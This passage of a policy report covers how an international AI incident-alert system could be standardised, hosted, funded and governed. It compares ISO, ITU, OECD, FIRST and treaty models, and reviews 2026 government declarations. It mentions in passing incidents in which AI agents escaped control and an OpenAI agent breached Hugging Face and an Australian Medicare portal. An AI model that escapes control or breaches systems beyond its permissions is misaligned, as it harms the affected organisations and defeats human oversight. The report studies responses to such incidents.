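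Texts that may affect policy or regulation take the slower route, in which governments decide. The study group puts a draft forward at one meeting, the ITU consults its member states, and the group decides at its next meeting. The draft fails if any government present opposes it. In June 2026 the security study group approved ten of 11 drafts that it had put forward six months earlier and turned down the other, on digital watermarking, according to ITU's *Executive Summary* (2026).

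ETSI and OASIS need fewer people to agree. At ETSI, four members can normally start a project, and the technical committee can approve a specification by itself. A full European Standard also needs a vote by national standards bodies. An OASIS committee publishes its draft for public comment and then approves it. Before the wider membership can make it an OASIS Standard, at least three organisations must state that they have used it. With a similar rule, ETSI might have found the missing commas in its AI incident format, since anyone who tried to load the file would have noticed them.

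The times in the table are rough, because drafting takes much longer for some subjects than for others.

| | ISO and IEC | ITU-T | ETSI | OASIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can propose | National members; some outside bodies | Governments and member companies | Members, usually four together | Members |
| Who approves | National members | Governments; companies also take part on the fast route | The committee; national bodies too for a European Standard | The committee, then the membership |
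| Usual time | Two to three years | Often years of drafting, then three to six months for approval | One to two years for a specification | One to two years |
| Price to read | Usually 50 to 200 Swiss francs | Free | Free | Free |
| Patent licences | Free or on reasonable terms | Same as ISO and IEC | Fair and reasonable terms | Each committee chooses; often royalty-free |

The price of an ISO standard is trivial for an AI company but could put off volunteer-run databases, small national response teams and programmers who write free software. ISO could reduce the problem by publishing the machine-readable part of the format at no charge, as it does for some other standards.

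Patents could make a standard more expensive to use, because a company that holds a patent on part of it may be able to charge everyone who uses it. ISO, IEC and the ITU therefore ask patent holders to declare whether they will license the patent for free, license it on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, or refuse. If a holder refuses, the standard has to leave that technology out. "Reasonable" terms can still include a fee, so a royalty-free commitment at the start would be much better for an alert format, which is useful only if nearly everyone can adopt it.

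### How CAP reached the ITU

According to OASIS, the need for CAP first became clear after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when the United States had no consistent way to inform the whole country. The Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004 showed that other countries also badly needed better warnings. OASIS approved CAP version 1.1 in October 2005.

The ITU's security study group took the fast route, agreeing in April 2007 that the text was ready and approving it that September as Recommendation X.1303. According to ITU's *Common alerting protocol (CAP 1.1)* (2007), the Recommendation is technically equivalent to the OASIS standard. The ITU's main addition was a compact binary version of the messages. OASIS had already finished the text, which helped by leaving the study group little to debate.

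The next version went less smoothly. OASIS approved CAP 1.2 in July 2010. That November Rutkowski, in *updating X.1303*, told OASIS that the ITU's text needed to catch up. He led the ITU group responsible for the text, but the ITU did not approve its *Common alerting protocol (CAP 1.2)* (2014) until March 2014, and the English version appeared online that October. For almost four years, a country that followed the ITU would have been using the older version. The differences were small, but CAP 1.2 did add a useful standard code for "all clear".

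### OCSF's missed deadline

Security products often record the same kind of event, such as a failed login, in different ways. OCSF defines common field names and structures so that software can compare logs from several suppliers. Common fields would have made it easier to match Hugging Face's logs with OpenAI's in July 2026.

The ITU project began in September 2019, before OCSF existed, as a plan for common security data formats, with support from the United States, China Mobile and the security company Symantec (ITU, *Vendor agnostic security data schemas for integrated cyber defence solutions*, 2019). In 2022 Cisco, IBM, Splunk, Amazon's cloud business AWS and other companies founded OCSF, building on Symantec's work. By early 2023 the ITU had a proposal to rewrite its draft to match OCSF. OCSF released its first full version that September and moved to the Linux Foundation in November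 2024 (Bly, *Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF) Joins the Linux Foundation*, 2024).

In March 2026, AWS's *OCSF Achieves ITU Support* announced that ITU member states had backed OCSF in December and that ratification would follow by June, but OCSF was not ratified by then. ITU's *Executive Summary* (2025), the record of the December meeting, does not list OCSF among the texts that the study group approved or put forward for approval, so the support was presumably informal. OCSF was on the slower route, where a draft has to be put forward at one meeting before the group can approve it at the next, so the June date was already unrealistic when AWS announced it.

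On 10 June 2026, the last day of the meeting at which the draft was due to be ratified, the ITU still listed it as "under study". It gave the project low priority and a new target of September 2027.

Two papers submitted in August suggest the text is still contested. One, from Russia, is titled "Critical issues in the new draft Recommendation" (ITU, 2026). In the other, the United Kingdom, Amazon and Cisco proposed a tenth revision to match OCSF's latest version and "repair" the catalogue of event types. The ITU restricts both papers to its members, so outsiders can't tell whether Russia's objections are technical or political. But if OCSF's own supporters thought the catalogue needed repair, some of the criticism may well be fair.

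The study group's next full meeting is in January 2027. If the group puts the draft forward then, it could approve the draft later that year, but a single government could still block approval.

An AI alert specification would probably follow a path more like OCSF's than CAP's. In December 2025 the same study group began work on guidelines for managing security incidents in generative AI services and put that project on the slower route from the start. AI incidents also involve national security and the reputations of large companies, so governments are likely to take more interest in the details than they did in a format for flood warnings.

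### What formal status changes

Under World Trade Organization rules, governments are supposed to base their technical regulations on a relevant international standard where one exists, unless it would be ineffective or inappropriate. A country that invented its own AI incident format might therefore have to explain why. However, these rules cover trade in products, so a duty on AI developers to report incidents may fall outside them.

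Formal status also makes a specification easier to cite in public procurement. In the European Union, a public buyer can refer to an international standard in a tender if the buyer also accepts equivalents. The EU has a separate procedure for recognising specifications from industry consortia for this purpose. Under EU product laws, a product that follows an officially cited European standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. An ISO or ITU text does not have this effect until a European body adopts it and the European Commission cites it.

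OpenChain (2025) reported as good news that ISO/IEC 18974 had appeared in discussions of standards for the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, on slide 67 of a presentation. The slide has no legal force, but it shows that the people choosing standards for the law knew about ISO/IEC 18974.

The larger benefit may be political. A ministry in Brazil or Indonesia can take part in the ITU and has a national member in ISO. It had no part in founding OCSF and may see OCSF as a format written by American technology companies. OASIS expected the ITU's approval of CAP to help bring the protocol into use worldwide.

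However, lawmakers do not always wait for a specification to gain formal status. The US communications regulator requires broadcasters to have equipment that can handle CAP messages, and its rules cite the OASIS version directly. An AI law could likewise cite a good consortium specification.

A standard approved by any of these bodies remains voluntary until a law or contract requires its use. Even if an approved AI alert standard had existed in July 2026, OpenAI would have been free to ignore it.

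Contracts could change this faster than legislation could. A hospital could require its AI supplier to send incident records in the standard format, and a cloud company could require the same of customers who run autonomous agents. OpenAI was a Hugging Face customer, so a clause in Hugging Face's terms of service might have covered the July breach. But many people an AI system could harm have no contract with its developer, and only a law would help them.

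### Speed, money and politics

The most obvious objection to formal standards for AI is that they take too long. Work on ISO/IEC 25870 began a year before the Hugging Face breach and should finish 15 months after it. Publication may take months more, even after a standard is approved. The ITU approved a standard for assessing AI foundation models in December 2025 and published it in March 2026, according to CADE's *ITU publishes new standard for assessing AI foundation models*.

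OCSF shows the mismatch more clearly. ITU's *7th revision of X.icd-schemas based on OCSF v1.4.0* (2025) dates from March 2025, and by August 2026 the study group had a proposal to move to version 1.9.0. A law that cited the ITU text by date could easily end up requiring a version most companies had stopped using.

The usual solution is to standardise a small, stable core and let extensions change faster. OCSF already works roughly like this, with a core schema and optional sets of fields for particular purposes. Version 1.8.0, released in March 2026, added a set for AI, including fields for the model in use and the amount of text it processed. AWS says new versions stay compatible with older ones, so companies can add these fields without rebuilding everything else.

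The core fields of an AI incident record are unlikely to change much, whatever AI systems can do in 2028, but the maintainers of an extension for AI agents could update it every few months. ISO and IEC also have procedures for keeping a standard as a database. This would suit lists such as types of harm, because committees could change single entries without reissuing the whole document.

Early publication also let companies build products with CAP 1.1 for nearly two years before the ITU approved it. Companies that build early risk relying on a faulty specification. With an open repository, the first programmer to find a mistake could propose a correction that everyone else could see. The formal text would still need an official correction, but users would not have to wait for it.

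The cost of taking part is harder to deal with. Between June 2026 and January 2027, ITU security experts planned meetings in Chongqing, Seoul, New York and Takamatsu, among other places. Most meetings allowed people to join remotely, but participants still have to read hundreds of papers and spend days in meetings. A large AI company can pay an employee to do this full-time, but a charity representing people harmed by AI probably can't. Open repositories are cheaper to join, but most people with time to work on them are also likely to be technology company employees.

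Governments and companies in a few countries do much of the writing. Of the 221 papers submitted to the ITU security study group's meeting in December 2025, China accounted for 84.5 and South Korea for 75.5, together 72% of the total. The United States accounted for four, Africa for seven and Latin America for none. (The halves come from joint papers.) These figures cover all security topics, not just incidents, and papers are not votes, but whoever writes the first draft has a lot of influence over what the others discuss. American companies that complain about the ITU could gain influence there by submitting more papers.

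Several bodies may also produce rival standards. *The Incident Detection Message Exchange Format version 2 (IDMEFv2)* (Lehmann, 2026) proposes another format for security incidents, through the body that writes the internet's technical standards. It covers physical threats and natural hazards as well as computer attacks, so it doesn't simply duplicate OCSF. But a response team that had to support both, along with STIX, ETSI's format and the future ISO one, would spend much of its time on converters. The formal bodies could avoid some of this by adopting the same text, as the ITU did with CAP. ISO, IEC and the ITU already develop some security standards jointly, including one on online age checks.

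Political disputes are especially damaging at the ITU because its rule on opposition lets one government hold up a text that all the others want. ISO and IEC are therefore the safer place to start for the AI incident record. The alert protocol has a stronger case for going to the ITU, which already looks after CAP, but its developers should publish and test it elsewhere first. If a government then blocked the ITU version, response teams could keep using the published specification, as OCSF's users do now.

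## Who could host the system and how it would be governed

No existing organisation is well suited to all the work of running a shared alert system. Bodies that most governments belong to tend to be slow and have few contacts at AI companies, while those closest to the companies leave out most governments. Dividing the work among several hosts would avoid much of this problem.

### Five separate jobs

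Running the system involves at least five jobs:

- **Maintaining the format.** Editors correct errors and add fields to the incident record a few times a year. They need programming skills and a process that outsiders can join.
- **Keeping the directory.** Someone records whom to contact at each company, response team and ministry, and checks that the telephone numbers still work.
- **Staffing the desk.** Duty officers receive notices at any hour, confirm who sent them and pass them on within minutes.
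- **Judging severity.** Somebody decides within a few hours, on incomplete facts, whether a notice becomes urgent.
- **Investigating.** Specialists spend months finding out what went wrong, with access to logs, staff and sometimes the model itself.

The directory and the desk belong together, because duty officers use the directory every day. These officers can also judge severity if they can reach outside experts quickly. Investigation should be separate, because an investigator may need to ask whether the desk sent a warning too late, and a company may tell the desk less during an incident if the same people will later write a public report on the company's mistakes.

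Aviation and shipping already divide safety work among separate bodies. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets international rules, but its member states investigate accidents. According to ICAO's *Regional safety cooperation*, some states that lack money or qualified staff pool their resources in regional investigation bodies, and ICAO runs a voluntary programme to assess them. Small countries could pool AI investigators in the same way. In shipping, MAIIF (2025), the charter of an international forum of marine accident investigators, gives the forum its own members and officers, but the forum works with the UN's shipping agency under a formal agreement.

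Keeping one officer on duty around the clock takes about five full-time employees, allowing for holidays and training, so a desk with two would need about ten. At 10,000 reports a year, the desk would handle about 27 a day. Recruiting ten qualified people would probably be harder than paying them. The Future Society notes that disclosure rules are based on the assumption that regulators have the expertise to interpret what developers tell them and the legal authority to act on it, which is rarely the case.

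When the jobs are divided among several bodies, information can get lost each time one hands a case to another. Even within one company, OpenAI, warnings from May and June 2026 failed to reach the right people. All the bodies should therefore use the same incident number for a case, and the one that runs the desk should be responsible for the case until it closes.

### Comparing the candidates

The table compares six possible hosts. One of them, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, links government institutes that test AI models. Governments launched it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes.

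| Candidate | Members | Mandate | Expertise | Speed | Funding | Access to company data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITU | 194 governments; companies join technical work | Telecommunications, standards, disaster warnings | Protocols | Slow to decide | Mostly government contributions | Little |
| OECD | Mostly wealthy countries; 44 in its AI partnership | Policy and statistics | Definitions and incident data | Slow | Government contributions and grants | What companies volunteer |
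| Industry consortium | Companies that join | Whatever its members agree | AI models | Fast | Members' fees | **Best**, but only for members |
| FIRST | More than 820 response teams | Cooperation among responders | Intrusions | Fast contacts, but no central desk | Mainly fees, sponsors and grants | Case by case |
| International Network | Ten at its launch | Research and testing | **Advanced models** | Could be fast, but has no desk | National budgets | Good where institutes have agreements with developers |
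| New treaty agency | Countries that ratify | Could be written for the purpose | It would have to hire | Years to create | Government contributions | Depends on national laws |

The ITU reaches more governments than any other candidate. CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* reports that 179 of the agency's 194 members attended its main conference in Doha in November 2026, and that its priorities include AI standards for security and interoperability. Members elect the agency's head, and Pham's *ITU re-elects Doreen Bogdan-Martin for second term as secretary-general* reports that she won 164 of 173 votes in Doha, so the current leadership has very broad support. ITU (2025) reports that the agency has published or is developing more than 470 AI standards, and that it is working on using AI to fill gaps in countries' disaster warning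 systems.

But writing standards is different from taking a call about an escaped agent, and the ITU has little contact with the engineers who could stop one. Governments also disagree about its role on the internet. Proposals before the Doha conference covered internet identifiers and the security of the domain name system. The Internet Society, a non-profit, opposed moving the ITU into work that other bodies already do. If the ITU ran a desk that issued incident numbers, the same argument could start again. The ITU would be more useful for passing alerts to countries that have no response team.

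The OECD is the natural choice to maintain the record's content, since it wrote the 29 fields that ISO is turning into a standard. But it has no comparable experience of running urgent operations, and China is not a member.

Industry bodies know the most about AI models, but their knowledge is limited to their members. The Frontier Model Forum does not include Hugging Face, and the Open Secure AI Alliance did not include OpenAI when it proposed SAFE, so neither could have connected the two companies as members.

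FIRST is much better at reaching victims, because its members serve banks, universities, governments and many other organisations. But it is an association of teams and has no duty desk of its own, and as a US corporation it has had to suspend members for legal reasons.

Among existing bodies, the International Network is perhaps best suited to judge how severe incidents are. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from the British policy institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) call it the most viable future home for international rapid-response teams. Its member institutes already test models together, and some have agreements with leading developers. But the network's new name describes research, and its members would need bigger budgets and a formal role in emergencies. China does not belong to this body either. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest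 building on existing trust within groups such as ASEAN, the EU, the G7 or the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries. That would be quick, but a ministry in Brazil, for example, might hesitate to send incident reports to a system that grew out of an intelligence alliance.

A new agency could be given exactly the right mandate. *The Case for a Global AI Observatory (GAIO), 2023* (Mulgan, Malone and colleagues, 2023) proposed a body modelled on the UN's climate science panel, with governments, scientific organisations and universities as members. Its first task would be to create a global incident database. It would also keep a register of important AI systems, track spending, study effects on jobs and health, draft model laws and publish an annual report. Mulgan and colleagues accept that it would have to work far faster than the climate panel and win support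 from the United States, China, the EU and India, among others. Only the first of its six tasks bears directly on alerts, and the alert system would be delayed if members had to agree on the other five before the body could open.

Treaty bodies are also hard to change, and an AI alert system may need to change its rules every year. In 2016 ICAO's member states agreed to add four seats to its 36-seat governing Council, but 128 of them had to formally approve the change. The 128th approval came almost ten years later, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *ICAO plans to expand its Council and Air Navigation Commission* (2026).

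The most practical option would probably be for FIRST and the government institutes to set up a small non-profit together to run the desk. The OECD and ISO would maintain the record format, the ITU would carry alerts to more countries, and national bodies would investigate. None of these organizations would have to change its basic role, but the founders would need to agree on who pays.

### China's new organisation and the UN's panel

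On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental body that aims to make AI beneficial, safe and fair. Twelve of the founders are Asian countries and ten are African, according to Stan's *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026), and Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela, Russia, Serbia and Belarus also signed. The UN Secretary-General attended the ceremony, but China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports that WAICO is outside the UN system.

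More countries, including Iran, Vietnam and Togo, signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026) reports that by 9 November WAICO had 38 founding members and China had become the first to ratify the agreement. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said at the time that China was still working to get the organisation running, with a focus on practical cooperation and training for developing countries.

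WAICO could not host an alert desk at the end of 2026 because it was not yet operating. An alert service might fit its broad aims, but China does not appear to have proposed one. WAICO includes several large countries where the OECD and the International Network have little reach. The United States is not a founding member, however, so WAICO would have no obvious route to most of the leading developers. It could still be useful as a regional hub that exchanges alerts with others. Chinese companies have also had escapes, such as the one at Alibaba, and a network without Chinese participants would miss those.

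In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up two bodies, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Assembly appointed the panel's 40 experts in February 2026 over American objections, and their main task is to write an annual report on the evidence about AI. The dialogue is a yearly meeting of governments and others. The first is planned for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027.

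Neither body could judge an alert overnight, but the scientific panel could study a year of anonymised incidents. Gabriel Accascina, who criticised SAFE in CircleID, wants UN bodies to formally request SAFE's combined findings and, in return, offer training in countries outside the alliance. This seems a better use of the UN's reach than asking a discussion forum to handle urgent alerts.

### What treaty bodies can do that standards bodies cannot

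A treaty can require a government to report an accident, which no standard can do by itself. The two closest models are the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the World Health Organization (WHO).

The reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet Union announced the accident only two days later, after a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which governments adopted that September, sets out a sequence for the next time:

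1. The country where the accident happened immediately notifies the IAEA and the countries that it may affect. It gives the time, the place and the nature of the accident.
2. The IAEA passes this on to its members and to anyone else at risk.
3. The first country sends whatever further details it has, including the weather, the protective measures it is taking and the cause, which it may give as an assumption. It then sends updates.
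4. Affected countries can ask for more, and the first country must respond promptly as far as it reasonably can.

Each party to the convention names a contact point that other countries can reach at any hour. The IAEA runs its own emergency centre around the clock.

WHO's national focal points, the offices that report disease outbreaks, must also be reachable at all times. A government must notify WHO within 24 hours of deciding that an event meets the criteria. WHO may also act on reports from journalists, doctors or other governments. It can ask the country concerned whether a report is true, and that country must give at least an initial reply within 24 hours. If the government refuses to cooperate and the danger is serious enough, WHO can share what it knows with other countries.

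For AI, this power to ask is probably more useful than the duty to notify. After Hugging Face's disclosure on 16 July 2026, an agency with this power could have asked every government with a major AI developer on its territory to check whether any such developer was running the agents. The American government would still have had to ask OpenAI, but it would have had to reply to the agency by a deadline.

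Intergovernmental bodies can also give files legal protection that a consortium cannot. Under a 1947 convention, the archives of UN specialised agencies such as the ITU and WHO are inviolable in the countries that have accepted it for those agencies. A court there cannot order the agency to hand over a company's incident report, whereas an American non-profit would normally have to obey a valid subpoena. The court could still demand the company's logs and its own copy of the report, but the protection might make the company's lawyers less nervous about sharing an early and possibly mistaken account.

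### When governments notify late

Covid-19 shows how little a duty to notify can achieve. On 31 December 2019, WHO learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan from a notice on the city health commission's website and an online disease-monitoring service. It asked China for information on 1 January and received it on 3 January. Several Chinese laboratories had worked out the virus's genetic sequence by the first days of January, but it did not become public until 11 January, when a team in Shanghai released it without official permission. WHO could urge China to share information, but it had no power to punish anyone for the delay.

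Wilkinson and colleagues attribute part of the wider failure to WHO, which had no enforcement mechanisms and was already weak when the pandemic began. They conclude that Covid-19 produced few or no lasting international arrangements. This slightly understates what followed, since governments amended the International Health Regulations in 2024 and adopted a Pandemic Agreement in 2025. But the paper is right that much of the agreement is non-binding.

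Sometimes no government gives notice. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. The IAEA asked governments in the region for information, and none reported an event that could explain it. Researchers later traced the cloud to the southern Urals, where Russia has a plant that reprocesses nuclear fuel. Russia denies that the plant was the source. The levels measured elsewhere in Europe were too low to harm people, so the duty to notify may not have applied.

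In each of these cases, people outside the government concerned provided the first warning or the missing information, which is another reason to let registered reporters send notices without a government's permission. An AI host would also face a problem that the IAEA mostly avoids, because a government may not know what an AI company is testing, whereas nuclear plants are licensed and report to a national regulator. A treaty that binds only governments would work poorly unless each government also required its developers to report.

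### ICANN and the cost of waiting for legitimacy

Early in 1998, the US government published a Green Paper on how to manage the internet's names and addresses. The process led to ICANN, a private non-profit in California that coordinates domain names and the numbers computers use to find one another. ICANN worked under agreements with the US Department of Commerce, which planned to hand over full responsibility by the autumn of 2000 but did not do so until 1 October 2016.

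Accascina contributed to the Green Paper, so he is criticising a process he took part in. He thinks private leadership was right, but that it was a mistake to assume accountability and international participation would be easy to add later. He wants a system like SAFE to include people from more countries before its pilot ends, and to give them equal access to testing. He argues that by the end of a pilot, the participants will already have settled the categories, the procedures and whom they trust.

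ICANN's history supports part of this argument. For years, governments including China and Brazil objected to the United States' special role in overseeing it, and the dispute intensified in 2013 after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance. Some of ICANN's most important safeguards came only when the United States gave up that role in 2016. Groups representing internet users, companies, technical experts and governments can now act together to reject ICANN's budget, remove its board or move the management of the central registries to another operator.

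But domain names worked throughout those 18 years. Designing for legitimacy at the start also doesn't guarantee that the design will last. ICANN tried this in 2000 by letting internet users around the world elect five of its directors, but it dropped direct elections two years later.

Countries that disliked ICANN had to keep using its system, because a website outside the common directory is almost impossible to find, but a government that distrusts an AI alert host can withhold its incident reports. Early legitimacy therefore matters more for alerts than it did for domain names. This difference is a stronger reason for Accascina's conclusion than ICANN's history is.

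National lighthouse authorities provide a partial counterexample. In 1957 they founded an association to coordinate technical standards for buoys, lights and other aids to navigation. IALA (2013), a draft from that association, set out a treaty to make it an intergovernmental organisation, which it became in 2024. The association had done useful work for 67 years without that status. But most of its founders were public authorities, so governments had less reason to distrust it than they would a club of AI companies.

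The host of an AI incident-alert system needs to settle early who may join, who may change the definition of an incident, and how members can replace the host. The question of definitions is the most urgent, because changing a category takes a lot of work once thousands of records use it. The host can start sending alerts before every country is on its board.

### Preparing agreements before a crisis

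Wilkinson and colleagues argue that rivalry between the United States and China makes binding global rules on AI nearly impossible for now, and that a serious crisis might briefly change this. They base the argument on interviews with crisis experts and three cases: the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry cyberattack of 2017 and Covid-19. Governments did best where they could give more power to existing institutions.

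Their first recommendation is to draft agreements in advance. Governments had a full American-led draft on phasing down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of industrial gases, years before they agreed to the Kigali Amendment in 2016. An advance draft should fix the core duties and the wording, leave other parts as modules that negotiators can adapt, and rely on existing enforcement mechanisms. For AI, governments could write a short early-notification agreement now. The main text would contain the duty to warn, the contact points and the confidentiality rules, and an annex would list the triggers, which are likely to change most often.

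Some preparation needs no treaty. The UN's digital technology office could write procedures for AI incidents that cross borders, and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, could extend its crisis arrangements to shocks caused by AI. The paper also recommends national emergency powers, with triggers defined in advance, that would let officials demand data quickly or restrict a system for a limited time, subject to court oversight. Developers would build in ways to shut their systems down and keep emergency lines open to governments, and everyone involved would rehearse the emergency procedures.

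Poorer countries would need more direct help. Wilkinson and colleagues propose regional crisis hubs and shared forensic laboratories. A ministry in Malawi could then send an unfamiliar log file to a regional laboratory instead of hiring its own AI forensics team. They also suggest that "middle powers" such as Canada, India, Singapore and Switzerland could serve as neutral venues.

The paper warns that crises produce little lasting cooperation when their origin is disputed, when people see the experts as political and when governments can blame a particular actor. All three conditions could easily apply if a dangerous agent escaped from an American or Chinese laboratory. Drafting an agreement in advance is sensible and takes little effort, but a desk that already handles small incidents would be more useful when a crisis came, whatever governments later agreed.

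### Rules for running the desk

The non-profit that ran the desk could have a board of 15, with five seats for governments, five for companies and response teams, and five for independent researchers and groups representing people harmed by AI. Changing the rules could require ten votes, including at least one from each group. No single government or company could then block a change, but a group could if all five of its members objected. Seats should also rotate among regions, or the same few countries might always hold them.

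Duty officers would decide on individual alerts using written criteria, and the board would review their decisions afterwards. The board should not vote on each alert, because a vote would take too long and companies would lobby to keep their names out of urgent messages.

Only duty officers and any outside experts they call in to judge severity need to see a raw report. Other members would receive an edited alert with the details they need to protect themselves. A regulator that wanted the original would have to use its own legal powers to get it from the company. The one exception should be an immediate danger to life, and companies should know about this exception before they send anything.

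Funding should come from several sources, such as governments, charities, and company fees that rise with revenue, and larger contributions should not bring extra votes. If no funder paid more than 20% of the budget, a reserve equal to one year's spending could cover the loss of the largest funder for five years. CVE nearly stopped in 2025 because it depended on one government contract. WHO had many funders but still had to cut its 2026–27 budget by about a fifth when the United States, its largest donor, decided to leave.

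An audit should check the desk's performance as well as its accounts. The IAEA runs exercises to check that national contact points respond, and the host of an AI alert system could similarly send unannounced test messages every quarter. It would publish how long each message took to arrive and how many contacts answered. Outside auditors would examine the log of who had opened confidential reports. They should also review a sample of notices that officers had judged not urgent, because the desk is unlikely to find its own missed warnings.

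Removing a member is the most delicate decision. Leaking confidential reports, knowingly sending false ones and repeatedly ignoring urgent requests would all be fair grounds. A removed member should lose its vote and its access to sensitive details but still be able to send and receive basic alerts, because it may be the first to know about a dangerous agent and its customers still need warnings.

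National sanctions could override such a rule, as FIRST's suspension of Huawei shows. Three legally separate desks would reduce that risk, and each could take over if a court order, a cyberattack or a lack of money closed another. With desks in Singapore, Switzerland and western Canada, staff could also cover nearly the whole day in ordinary working hours. But they would have to hand over open cases two or three times a day, which would require a strict routine.

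The host also needs a plan for its own failure. It should publish its software and formats under licences that let anyone reuse them, and keep encrypted copies of its directory and open cases with a standby operator. The founders could appoint the host for five years at a time and agree on when to replace it early, for instance if it failed two quarterly tests in a row or had less than six months' funding left. Once a year, the standby operator should run the whole service for a day, so that members can fix any problems before they need it to take over.

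## Alerts between governments that distrust one another

In autumn 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, and other governments and companies proposed wider plans for sharing reports. None of these arrangements appeared to be carrying alerts by late November.

### What governments agreed to in autumn 2026

| Date | Arrangement | Who took part | Position on incidents |
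|---|---|---|---|
| 21 September | Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | Leaders or ministers from 20 countries, and the European Commission | Governments should share reports of serious safety incidents |
| 23 September | Sam Altman's proposal to the UN Security Council | OpenAI | Countries should grade and report incidents in the same way |
| 25 September | US–China channel | The two governments | They will set up a channel |
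| 28 October | Lawrence Wong's pilot | Singapore, as proposer | Interested countries could try out voluntary reporting |
| 9 November | Paris Declaration | Nine governments and nine companies | They will share information and explore a joint mechanism |

American and Chinese officials discussed early warnings in New York before President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. The result was one sentence in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026): the two countries "agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", where SI stands for super intelligence. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported the same commitment from the Chinese side. A few hours before the White House released the fact sheet, Kelly,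 Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement, and the fact sheet's one sentence hardly changes that. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was also unclear which incidents would qualify and what each side would tell the other.

In a speech on 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said either government could use the channel to warn the other quickly about a serious incident involving its own models (EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026)). He gave no start date and did not explain how officials would handle an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026)). After the two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent highlighted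 a different result, an agreement that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. He also called Chinese models "dangerous" and wanted American laboratories to stay ahead of them (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The presidents' next meeting is due in Miami in mid-December.

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) has far more supporters but commits them to nothing specific. Its signatories ask companies to accept mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation. They ask governments to coordinate standards, including "shared reporting of serious safety incidents", and UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds. The signatories include Norway,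 Finland, Germany, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa, but not the United States, China, France, Japan or the United Kingdom.

Two days later, AI company leaders addressed the Security Council and called for international safety standards (Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules*). Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wanted countries to use comparable tests of what models can do, common severity grades and fast reporting procedures. He also wanted governments, operators of critical infrastructure and technical experts to exchange news of weaknesses and threats over secure channels. According to the Taiwanese news report *AI事故誰通報？* (林, 2026), he named no organisation to receive the reports and no deadline for sending them. A policy paper that OpenAI had published on 21 September proposed that the United States lead the work through national AI safety institutes and standards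 bodies. It listed institutes in ten other countries, but not China. OpenAI also said that its standards would not amount to licensing or compulsory approval before release, and that each government would decide whether to put them into law. A company that has had serious incidents has an interest in where the threshold lies, so governments should not let developers set it alone.

Wong, Singapore's prime minister, proposed a smaller, voluntary pilot at an online leaders' meeting hosted by Finland and Norway. Most information about the safety of advanced AI comes from developers, and he wanted reports from the governments, businesses and others who use it. These would cover serious failures and near misses, including events that no law requires anyone to report. Participants would agree on categories and on what to record, look for secure ways to exchange reports while respecting security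 and commercial secrets, and then decide whether a wider scheme could work. Finland and Norway promised expert talks but gave no timetable and did not announce that anyone had accepted the pilot, according to EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026).

The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) comes closest to a plan for a shared alert system. Its signatories commit to "information sharing, reporting and early warning systems" and describe rapid alerts as essential. They want to build on existing arrangements, including those in cybersecurity. The more detailed wording is weaker, and the declaration does not require anyone to send an alert. The signatories "recognize the value" of classifying incidents in the same way and of sharing timely information about serious cyber incidents, AI control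 incidents and early signs of serious harm. They also see value in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help, and what its scope could be".

Some other promises in the declaration are firmer. Governments will offer whistleblowers secure and confidential channels, and developers will build ways to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. The shutdown commitment would cover tests like OpenAI's in July 2026.

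The governments of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom signed the Paris Declaration. So did Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. The United States and China again did not sign, nor did Germany, India, South Korea and Singapore. Google, Meta, Amazon and all the Chinese developers are also missing. Both companies in the July breach signed, but the United States, the government best placed to question OpenAI, did not. Australia, whose Medicare portal an OpenAI agent breached, signed the Call for Control but not the Paris Declaration.

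### Running a channel between two governments

*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Karson and Koh of the AI policy research group IAPS, outlined a design for such a channel after the U.S. and Chinese presidents met in Beijing in May. The channel would be voluntary and would carry only technical facts about incidents. It would cover shared dangers, such as malfunctions, loss of control and the theft of a model by criminals, and leave hostile acts by either state to other channels.

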